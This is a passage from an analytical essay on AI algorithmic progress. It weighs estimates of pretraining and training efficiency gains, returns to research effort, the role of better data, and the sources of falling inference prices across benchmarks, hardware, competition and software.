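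Christiano's question from the chess debate, whether new methods are better at every scale or only on bigger computers, also applies here. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which a miniature Vision Transformer, a more recent type of classifier, performed poorly when restricted to the compute of a 1989 network. A fit across networks of all sizes counts improvements that only help with large amounts of compute, while a test at AlexNet's level mostly leaves them out. Both rates are valid, but the slower one is the better guide to progress on fixed hardware.

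### Returns to research effort in vision

Image recognition also provides an estimate of r that later forecasts rely on heavily. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the method, which uses the number of different authors publishing relevant work as the input and the average growth rate of training efficiency as the output. Eth and Davidson give a median estimate of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

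This estimate lies on the other side of the threshold from the chess estimate of 0.83, but it is much weaker evidence. The chess estimate uses hundreds of measurements of Stockfish. For vision, Erdil and colleagues had only a single average growth rate, so they had to start from broad prior assumptions about the parameters and update them on that one data point. They therefore could not check whether the model fits, and Epoch AI puts more weight on chess for this reason.

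The result also depends on the growth rate used. Replacing the 9-month doubling time with 16 months would lower the result from 1.4 to about 0.8, by the rough method of dividing growth rates. Forethought applies the same 9-to-16 ratio as one of several adjustments in its model of a takeoff on fixed hardware.

Author counts are also a poor measure of effort. They treat all researchers as equally productive and miss ideas from other fields, such as the transformer, which came to vision from language modelling. A broader count would probably have grown more slowly, since young fields start from a low base, and slower growth would raise r. Computing power for experiments grew too, and the estimate attributes its contribution to the researchers. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, counted papers instead of authors and still got a central estimate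 above 1 for vision. But they calculate that if compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input and stops growing, the effective value of r is a third as large, which would reduce 1.4 to about 0.5.

The r estimate of 1.4 is for training efficiency, but the feedback loop depends on runtime efficiency. With the same author counts, the inference doubling times of 13 to 15 months would give an r of roughly 0.8 to 1.0. That range is based on only two comparisons between pairs of networks, which is too little evidence to conclude that the true value is below 1. Still, the runtime data in this field provide no reason to raise the estimate above the one for training.

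## The estimate that pretraining efficiency triples each year

The 3x estimate for language models comes from the same kind of analysis that Erdil and Besiroglu used for image classifiers. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which better methods have the same effect as more parameters or more data.

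Ho and colleagues measured performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen. The texts were WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper articles. Researchers have reported results on these texts for long enough to compare models a decade apart, whereas models soon score near the maximum on most tests of knowledge or reasoning. Ho and colleagues found over 400 models and had enough information to use 231 of them.

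They began with the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which loss falls as a model gains parameters (N) and training tokens (D). To represent better methods, they let each parameter and each token become more effective over time:

**loss = A / (N × e^(pt))^α + B / (D × e^(qt))^β**

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, p and q are the yearly growth rates of effectiveness, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. A model with N parameters performs like an older one with N × e^(pt) parameters. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the yearly gain in training efficiency is e^(p + q). The original law also includes a minimum loss that no model can beat. The data were too noisy to estimate it, and leaving it out made no practical difference to the halving time.

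The team compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. The version they chose gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, usually rounded to 3x, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. Pooling the ten best versions gives a similar central figure but an interval of 1.6x to 256x. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which formula is right. Epoch AI now gives an interval of 1.5x to 64x, based on updated data.

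Only the gain in p directly lowers running costs. Ho and colleagues attributed 81% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3 to larger models and more data, 17% to more efficient use of data and 2% to more efficient use of parameters. This breakdown is fragile, as noted earlier, but if it is right, very little of the 3x would make a model cheaper to run unless developers overtrain.

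A more basic difficulty is that compute and methods improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. The formula also assumes that every lab has equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

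### Newer estimates

The 2024 estimate covers only text prediction, and its data end before developers began training models to reason at length. Later studies use newer models and benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Their central estimates range from about 3x to 60x a year, and much of that spread comes from differences in method.

Some researchers pick a level of capability, find each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fit a line to those models' training compute over time. This requires few assumptions, but the line may be based on only three or four models, and it will be far too steep if the first model to reach the level used compute wastefully. Others fit a statistical model to all the data, as in the 2024 paper, but the result depends on an assumed relationship between compute, time and capability.

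Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried both approaches. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. To estimate k they needed models that differed in compute but not in method. They had three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a gain of about 6x.

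The result is very sensitive to k. With the value for Llama 2 (0.20), the same rise in b gives 4.4x, and with the value for Llama 3.1 (0.12) it gives 12x. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1x to 50x across the three families. Estimating k from all models instead of from families lowers the result to 2.7x. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this approach attributes some of the improvement in methods to compute. A plain regression on compute and release date gives 20x. Lines through the most efficient models give a median of 10x and range from 2x to 400x.

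*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. Horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or 3.3x a year. The horizon grew roughly as training compute to the power 0.45, an exponent estimated from only two model families, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. With that exponent, a 3.3x longer horizon takes about 14x more effective compute. Actual training compute grew about 4x a year, which leaves about 3.5x a year for better software (95% interval 2x to 37x). This matches the 2024 estimate, even though it includes some of the gains from post-training.

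The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He drew lines through models from 2023 to 2025 to show how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability level falls, measuring capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median line falls 16x a year, and an average with weights he chose by judgement falls about 60x. He expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. One line falls 30,000x a year, partly because it starts with xAI's Grok 3, whose level Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with much less compute. Without Grok 3, that line still falls more than 3,000x a year.

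Scher distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up, which means matching an existing capability with less compute. Catch-up can be faster because developers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the outputs of models that have reached it. He checked his result against two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 40x a year.

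In the Epoch AI essay that gives the 10x estimate used earlier, Ho also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The two models used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and Ho infers an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year. A gain of 10x a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but Ho does not think their algorithms look different enough to explain that.

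| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model of text prediction | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model of benchmark scores | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Lines through efficient models | 10x (median) | 2x to 400x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical model of time horizons | 3.5x | 2x to 37x |
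| MIRI | Lines through efficient models | 16x (median), 60x (weighted) | 2x to 200x around an overall view of 20x |
| Epoch AI | Judgement | 10x | 2x to 50x |

### Gains that grow with training compute

None of these estimates identifies the improvements that produced the gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on *The Price of Progress*, tried to find them by experiment. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they could account for only a small part of the measured gain in small models.

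They took a small transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made a difference of less than 2x. All the improvements together, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs (the recurrent networks that preceded them), saved 7.9x. Multiplying the individual savings gives 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for mixture of experts, better datasets and better tokenizers (which split text into tokens) bring the total to about 76x, compared with 22,000x from extrapolating the 2024 estimate.

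Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000x figure. Their data contain no direct example of a gain even half that large, and they suspected that some new methods help only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. In the version Epoch AI quotes, the transformer was 6.3x as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied its advantage by about 2.6. The revised paper gives 7.9x and 29x at two levels of loss.

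Removing all the later refinements to the transformer made the model less efficient by about the same factor at every size tested, so their value did not grow with scale. The other change whose value does grow is the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between parameters and data to the Chinchilla rule. The two rules are about equally efficient within the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied, but the Chinchilla rule is more efficient in larger runs.

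Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute levels (about 10²² FLOP), the transformer accounts for a 352x gain, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7x and everything else for 2.6x. The total is 3,360x since 2012, or about 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% comes from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. The remaining 6.5x gap with the 2024 estimate could come from better data, better tokenizers, smaller innovations they did not test, or errors in the extrapolation.

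The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extends the trend by five orders of magnitude. Over that range, the transformer's advantage grows about 120x if it rises 2.6x with each tenfold increase in compute, but only about 50x if it rises 2.2x. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better settings for large LSTMs might narrow their gap with transformers. When the team varied the difference in slopes by 25% in either direction, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule still accounted for most of the gain.

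If the finding holds, it changes what a 3x yearly gain means. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives a hypothetical example in which developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then make them larger every year without changing the method. If the advantage over LSTMs is ten times greater at the scale of 2025, the usual analysis would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms since 2018, even though nobody had improved them.

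The measured rate therefore depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that mixture-of-experts transformers gain 63% a year relative to LSTMs as training runs grow, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2x. Progress has also been much slower for developers with little compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms may have made training only about 20x more efficient over a decade, compared with a 32x gain from hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law. The dependence on scale also matters for the feedback loop, because AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could not count on larger training runs to raise efficiency.

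Growing scale can't be the whole explanation, though. Epoch AI points out that models improved in the year before its 2026 essay without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data explains that improvement more easily.

### Differences between developers

Whitfill's objection to the 2024 estimate was that labs differ in the quality of their methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured those differences. They collected results for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and fitted this model:

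**log-odds of score = effect of compute + effect of release period + effect of developer + remainder**

The release period captures improvements that all developers share. These improvements produced a 7.5x gain between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the shared gain was about 3.5x a year, close to the 2024 estimate despite the different data and benchmark.

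The differences between developers were larger than the shared gain. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Models from the same developer also varied widely, with a 41x difference in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Some of this may be because Mertens and colleagues count only the compute used in a model's own training run. A developer that trains on text from a larger model looks more efficient than it is, because the total excludes the larger model's compute. This could help explain Microsoft's result, since its Phi models are a well-known example of training on synthetic data (text generated by other models).

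With gaps this large, a line through the most efficient models can reflect a change of developer as well as progress over time. Mertens and colleagues looked at the smallest models that score at least 15% on MMLU-Pro after a correction for guessing. Among major developers, the compute required fell 50x in about two years. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000x.

At the frontier, by contrast, the compute used for the best model rose almost 5,000x, and compute explains 80% to 90% of performance. Better methods have mattered much more for improving small models than for improving the best ones. The fall in prices at fixed capability depends largely on small models, and Mertens and colleagues think these models' efficiency gains are probably one of the main causes of that fall.

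### Better data

Training efficiency also improves when a developer uses better text. Ho's 2024 analysis could not separate the effect of better text from that of better algorithms, because both reduce the number of tokens needed. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data accounts for most of the measured gain and that "algorithmic progress" is therefore a misleading name.

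The most direct evidence comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026). Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb. The developers of UltraFineWeb trained a classifier to choose web pages likely to improve a model's performance.

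With 10¹⁹ FLOP per training run, better data cut the compute needed by 12x over the six years, and better recipes cut it by 3.7x. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different data. Switching from the oldest recipe and data to the newest gave a combined gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x in total. That is a third of the product of the separate gains, so ablations of single changes may overstate the total here too.

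The yearly figure is about half of the 3x estimate. Patel and Han suggest that their runs may be too small to show gains that depend on scale, and that different recipes, datasets or benchmarks would change the result. The split between data and recipes may also differ in large models. Large models can absorb more poor text than small ones, which have little spare capacity, and strict filtering may leave too little text for a long training run. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are selections from the same web archive, so gains from better data will eventually run out unless developers can add new or synthetic text.

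Other comparisons of datasets show smaller gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study in which most older web datasets were within 3x of one another in efficiency, although the study reported a 10x gain for the new dataset it introduced.

Better data may be one of several reasons that reproducing GPT-2 has become cheaper. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training the model in 2019, and nanochat, a small open project, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes, who describes himself as a non-expert, guesses that this 600x reduction could consist of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from faster code and 8x from better data. Excluding hardware leaves a 100x reduction over seven years, or 1.9x a year, which is close to what Gundlach and colleagues and Patel and Han found by experiment.

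### What the 3x leaves out

The 2024 estimate excludes post-training, the stage in which developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions, use tools or reason. Later studies include some of the benefit, because post-training raises benchmark scores, but developers publish too little about its compute for others to measure its efficiency properly. Epoch AI lists an estimate by Anthropic that post-training efficiency also improves 3x a year. Multiplying the two rates would give 9x a year, close to Ho's guess of 10x. However, Anthropic called its figure informal and gave no reasoning for it.

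Some gains from post-training make a model more expensive to run. Early reasoning models performed about as well on science and mathematics benchmarks as conventional models with ten times the training compute, but they generated far more tokens per answer. In Scher's pair of Qwen models, the newer one cost more to run on the same tests because it used many more tokens. Scher scores reasoning models at their highest effort setting, so part of his 16x to 60x estimate reflects extra computation at runtime.

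The 3x estimate also does not include data improvements that do not help a model predict Wikipedia or newspaper text. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on expert-written examples and on practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Byrnes expects this spending to improve results on benchmarks and in applications, but probably not in text prediction.

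For a comparison with inference prices, the estimate's largest omission is techniques that lower only running costs, such as quantization, speculative decoding and grouped-query attention. Grouped-query attention reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text, so a provider can serve more users on each chip. Meta used it in Llama 3, but it does not show up as a gain in Patel and Han's results. FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, sped up some training runs by as much as 3x, according to Byrnes. It would not appear in a measure of training compute either, because it does not reduce the FLOP count.

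## Epoch AI's measurement of falling token prices

Token prices do reflect these techniques, along with everything else that makes inference cheaper. In *Welcome to LLMflation*, Appenzeller (2024) tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a set score on MMLU and concluded that it falls 10x a year. He published the estimate with a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and gains from optimism about them, but his method is simple enough to check.

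He compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, using prices from archived web pages. In November 2021, only GPT-3 scored at least 42%, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached the same score for $0.06, one-thousandth of the price. GPT-4 was the first model to reach 83%, in March 2023. The price for that score fell by a factor of 62 in 20 months, or about 12 per year.

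The 42% threshold is low, since guessing among MMLU's four options scores 25%. Appenzeller warned that developers may have trained models on MMLU's questions. He also thought the price decline might slow because some of its causes, such as the move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, might not continue. The best models had not become cheaper. OpenAI's o1 cost $60 per million output tokens in late 2024, the same as GPT-3 at launch.

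### Six benchmarks and a fitted line

Epoch AI published a broader study in March 2025, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. It uses MMLU and five other benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), MATH-500 and MATH level 5 (mathematics), HumanEval (coding) and Chatbot Arena, which calculates Elo ratings from people's votes between two chatbots' answers.

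Whenever a model beat all earlier models on a benchmark, Epoch AI used its score as a threshold. They went through the models in order of release and kept each one that met the threshold at a lower price than any before it. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these prices over time, and its slope gives the yearly fall. They reported a result only if the line had at least four entries, counting a later price change for the same model as a new entry.

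Providers charge different prices for the tokens a model reads (input) and writes (output), so the team took a weighted average, counting the input price three times and the output price once. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, which gives (3 × 30 + 60) / 4, or $37.50. For open-weight models, the team used the median price across providers.

Prices fell by between 9x and 900x a year, with a median of 50x. The table shows six of the lines, with yearly rates calculated from Epoch AI's fitted prices.

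| Benchmark and level | Entries | First and last price | Months | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 | $3.25 to $0.12 | 18 | 9x |
| MMLU, GPT-3 | 9 | $60.00 to $0.07 | 34 | 12x |
| MMLU, GPT-4 | 5 | $37.50 to $0.18 | 23 | 16x |
| GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 | 6 | $37.50 to $0.12 | 21 | 40x |
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 | 6 | $37.50 to $0.07 | 19 | 77x |
| GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o | 4 | $7.50 to $0.12 | 7 | 900x |

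The MMLU line at GPT-3's level nearly matches Appenzeller's estimate, as expected, since both start with GPT-3 at $60 and end with a small model at six or seven cents. Three of the other lines all start with GPT-4 at $37.50, yet their rates differ by a factor of almost five, so the rate depends heavily on the benchmark.

### GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond

The 40x line is the one that Epoch AI uses as its main example. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, and five later models reached that score at successively lower prices:

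| Model | Release | Score | Price | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

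From the first model to the last, the price fell by a factor of 312 in 1.75 years, or about 27x a year (312^(1/1.75)). The fitted line falls from $53.03 to $0.08 over the same period, a factor of about 660, or about 40x a year.

The two rates differ because the price did not fall evenly. In these data it fell 2.5x in the first eight months, 115x in the next six, and hardly at all in the last seven. When most of a drop comes in the middle, the best-fitting line is steeper than a line joining the two ends. Here the best-fitting line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. The drop in the middle was also more gradual than it appears in these data. Google launched Gemini 1.5 Flash at a higher price and cut it to this level only in August 2024, but the data list the lower price from May.

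Neither rate holds quality fixed, because Phi 4 scored 20 points above the threshold. A model that scored exactly 33% might have been even cheaper in December 2024, if one had been available. The threshold is also uncertain. GPQA Diamond's questions have four options, so 33% is only 8 points better than guessing, and Epoch AI puts the standard error of its scores at around 3 points. The team had no score for the original GPT-4 and assumed that it matched the June 2023 version. Claude 3 Haiku qualified only by tying with that version's score.

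### The 900x line

The fastest trend covers just four models and seven months. GPT-4o scored 53% on GPQA Diamond in May 2024 at $7.50 per million tokens, and Phi 4 matched it in December at $0.12, about 62 times less. The 900x annual rate comes from extrapolating the trend to a full year.

Even that rate depends on Phi 4 scoring exactly 53%. If it had scored one point lower, the next models to qualify would have been DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18. Fitting a line to those prices gives a decline of about 150x a year. One or two questions on one test can thus change this line's rate by a factor of six. The top of Epoch AI's range would fall less, to roughly 700x, because two mathematics lines at GPT-4o's level are nearly as steep.

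The method also adds an entry only when the price reaches a new low. If no cheaper model appears for several months after the last entry, the line stays as steep as before. This raises all the rates somewhat, most of all for short lines.

Launch prices probably widen the range further. Each line starts with a model that has just set a record on its benchmark, when its developer has little competition and can charge a premium. A short line mostly covers the period when that premium disappears, while a long line also averages in years when prices fell more slowly. The 9x line starts with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already cheap.

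All the fastest trends began after January 2024. When Epoch AI dropped the earlier data, the median rate of decline rose from 50x to 200x a year, and prices also fell faster for performance levels first reached before 2024. The team concluded that price declines had accelerated. Better technology may be only part of the reason. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points to a break in the price trend around May 2024 and suggests that cheap open models forced down the prices of later proprietary ones. Among open-weight models alone, prices fell less, and more evenly across levels of quality. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that shrinking profit margins explained the declines, but it did not model their causes.

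### Scores that overstate quality

The reliability of a price estimate for a fixed capability depends on how well that capability is measured. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 71% on HumanEval in June 2023 and GPT-4 scored 67%. By this measure, the price of GPT-4's coding ability fell 11x within three months of GPT-4's release. But on Chatbot Arena, where people judge the answers, GPT-4 rated about 80 points above GPT-3.5 Turbo.

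Benchmark questions can find their way into training data, and developers can choose training data with a benchmark in mind. Epoch AI thinks this has become more common since 2024, when the fastest price declines also began. This is a particular concern for small models, which set most of the record low prices. In its later essay on inference costs, Epoch AI noted that models trained by distillation tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in use. If so, the price of doing the work that the benchmarks represent has fallen less than the measured price.

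In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 prices, covering 3,208 models, with 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how fast prices fall at constant quality. Leaving out the benchmarks with signs of contamination hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the rate of price decline by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which is large compared with his estimate of 2.1x a year for the decline itself. A benchmark can therefore rank models well enough and still be a poor basis for measuring how fast prices fall.

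That 2.1x is far below Epoch AI's range. The most likely reason is that Zhu's index tracks prices across the whole market, while Epoch AI tracks only the cheapest model above each threshold. Zhu's figure also covers a different period, 2025 and 2026. When he measured how fast prices fell for the same model over time, as statistical agencies usually do for software, he got only 1.1x a year. Nearly all of the decline came from new models, not from price cuts on old ones.

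### What the price per token leaves out

The study's main weakness is that it ignores how many tokens a model uses, which matters most for reasoning models. Epoch AI recognised this and excluded reasoning models, which made the remaining comparisons fairer but left out the type that was then becoming dominant at the frontier.

For the models it included, Epoch AI compared six trends in price per token with the full cost of running the benchmark and found similar declines. The largest gap was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level of performance on GPQA Diamond, where the price per token fell 400x a year and the cost of running the test fell 200x.

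The problem is more serious for later models. *MALBO* (2025), a paper on choosing language models for teams of AI agents, compares Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which have similar token prices. Running the same benchmark cost $1,888 with Grok 4 and $817 with Sonnet 4.5. A study of token prices would rank Qwen 3 as the cheapest of the three, but running the benchmark with it cost $934, more than with Sonnet 4.5.

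Epoch AI later became more cautious about its price study. In December 2025, *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* listed the study among Epoch's most popular work of the year and described the result as a price drop of "10x and larger". Two months later, Epoch wrote in an essay on inference costs that the study "isn't ideal evidence" because it leaves out reasoning models and tasks where longer answers are worth paying for, and because it is unusually vulnerable to contamination. Epoch estimated that the cost of a given capability falls "very roughly" 5x to 10x a year, the same range that Gundlach and colleagues had found from the cost of whole benchmark runs. It also suggested that the decline could slow, since there is probably a size below which distillation cannot give a model strong general abilities as an agent.

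### The revised figure of 13x a year

In September 2026, Epoch AI switched from measuring the price per token to measuring the cost per question. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) calculated the lowest cost per question of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, with reasoning models included. That cost has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13x a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard had no rate for inference prices in November 2026, so Roodman's estimate is Epoch AI's most recent.

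The range is much narrower than before. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, reports that costs fell 7x to 10x a year for games and 16x to 19x for mathematics. Costs can still fall much faster in individual cases. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 per question with a model from OpenAI's o3 series. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold fall, or more than 80x a year.

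The rate also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 75x a year at first but only 4.7x a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology remove it. The same pattern would explain much of the spread in the 2025 study, where the 900x line covers the first seven months after GPT-4o and the 12x line covers almost three years after GPT-3. The early rate is 25 times the 3x estimate for pretraining efficiency, while the later rate is not far above that estimate.

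The average price customers pay has fallen more slowly than 13x a year. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that American businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 in September. At that rate, the price would fall about 2.9x in a full year, though March was a peak. Some of the drop probably came from businesses switching to cheaper models, since frontier models' share of usage fell from 53% to 45% between early August and September.

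The cost of answering benchmark questions also excludes much of the cost of real work. One reader of Roodman and Bye's summary argued that the total cost of finished work must fall much more slowly than the cost of an answer, because it includes failed attempts, checking and a person's approval. Zhu similarly found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than token prices fell. The lowest price of reaching an old score can still keep falling if most models on the market use more tokens than the cheapest adequate model.

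## Splitting the price decline into hardware, competition and software

A fall of 13x a year in the cost of an answer can come from better software, cheaper chips or thinner margins, and neither of Epoch AI's price studies separates them. Gundlach and colleagues tried to do so in *The Price of Progress* (released November 2025, revised March 2026). They concluded that software alone makes a fixed level of performance about 3x cheaper each year, the same number as the best-known estimate for pretraining. Their result is sensitive to the regression they used, their comparison between open-weight and other models, and the rate at which they assumed chips improve.

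### The cost of a whole benchmark run

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running an entire benchmark on each model, including the extra tokens that reasoning models use. They multiplied Epoch AI's published counts of the tokens models use on its benchmarks by prices from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tracks AI models and their providers. They recovered old prices from Internet Archive copies of the firm's website, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and used the cheapest provider for each model.

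They used three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a set of practice papers for the American mathematics competition AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes reported bugs in real software. GPQA Diamond supplied the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models. SWE-bench Verified supplied only 21 prices for 19 models. For each benchmark they fitted

**ln(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × years**

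where logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)). This transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 90% to 95% counts almost four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₁ captures how much more a better score costs at any one time, and β₂ captures how the cost of the same score changes from year to year. A β₂ of −1.67, for example, means that the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

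The main results cover only cost-efficient models. They exclude any model that scored worse and cost more than an earlier one, on the grounds that a user who cares about money would never choose it. The table gives results for this group and for all models.

| Benchmark | Models | Fall in cost per year | 90% interval | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Cost-efficient | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 53 |
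| GPQA Diamond | Cost-efficient, open-weight | 4.6x | 2.2x to 9.6x | 35 |
| GPQA Diamond | All | 3.8x | 2.1x to 6.8x | 135 |
| GPQA Diamond | All open-weight | 1.2x | 0.6x to 2.4x | 72 |
| AIME | Cost-efficient | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 42 |
| AIME | Cost-efficient, open-weight | 4.7x | 1.9x to 11.3x | 30 |
| AIME | All | 7.0x | 3.7x to 13.2x | 109 |
| AIME | All open-weight | 2.7x | 1.4x to 5.2x | 55 |
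| SWE-bench Verified | Cost-efficient | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32.2x | 13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 1.6x | 0.4x to 6.9x | 21 |

A value below 1x means costs rose, so the SWE-bench data are consistent with no progress. This uncertainty matters because fixing software is the closest of the three to the work AI companies would want to automate. The SWE-bench costs also rely partly on current prices for cached tokens (text the provider has already processed), because the team had no historical prices for them.

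The intervals are probably too narrow for the other benchmarks as well. The regression treats every price as independent, but a model whose price changed appears more than once, and models from the same developer have a lot in common.

The rate of decline also varies widely by level of performance. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA Diamond score, the cost of achieving the highest scores fell 31x a year, while the cost of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7x. Epoch AI had found the same pattern in token prices. The 5.3x figure is an average across these levels and may not describe any of them well.

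### Open-weight models and the effect of competition

To separate technology from competition, Gundlach and colleagues compared the price decline among all models with the decline among open-weight models. Open-weight models already face strong competition, so their prices should stay close to the cost of computation. If so, the fall in their prices reflects better software and cheaper chips, and any additional fall among all models reflects shrinking margins. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 5.3x a year among all models and 4.6x among open-weight ones, and dividing the two gives 1.2x a year for competition. On AIME, the declines were 11.7x and 4.7x, which gives 2.5x.

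They then divided the open-weight rates by 1.43x a year for chips, which leaves 3.2x for software on GPQA Diamond and 3.3x on AIME.

| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in cost | 5.3x | 11.7x |
| Competition | 1.2x | 2.5x |
| Hardware | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| Software | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| Software's share on a logarithmic scale | 70% | 48% |

The software estimates for the two benchmarks agree closely, but the competition estimates imply that margins shrank twice as fast for mathematics as for science questions. There is no obvious reason for this, since the same companies sell the same models for both. Noise could explain the difference. If the rates for all models and for open-weight models were independent, the 90% interval for competition would run from about 0.4x to 3.4x on GPQA Diamond and from 0.8x to 8x on AIME. The samples overlap, so the true intervals may be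 narrower, but the data do not clearly show that competition affected prices on either benchmark.

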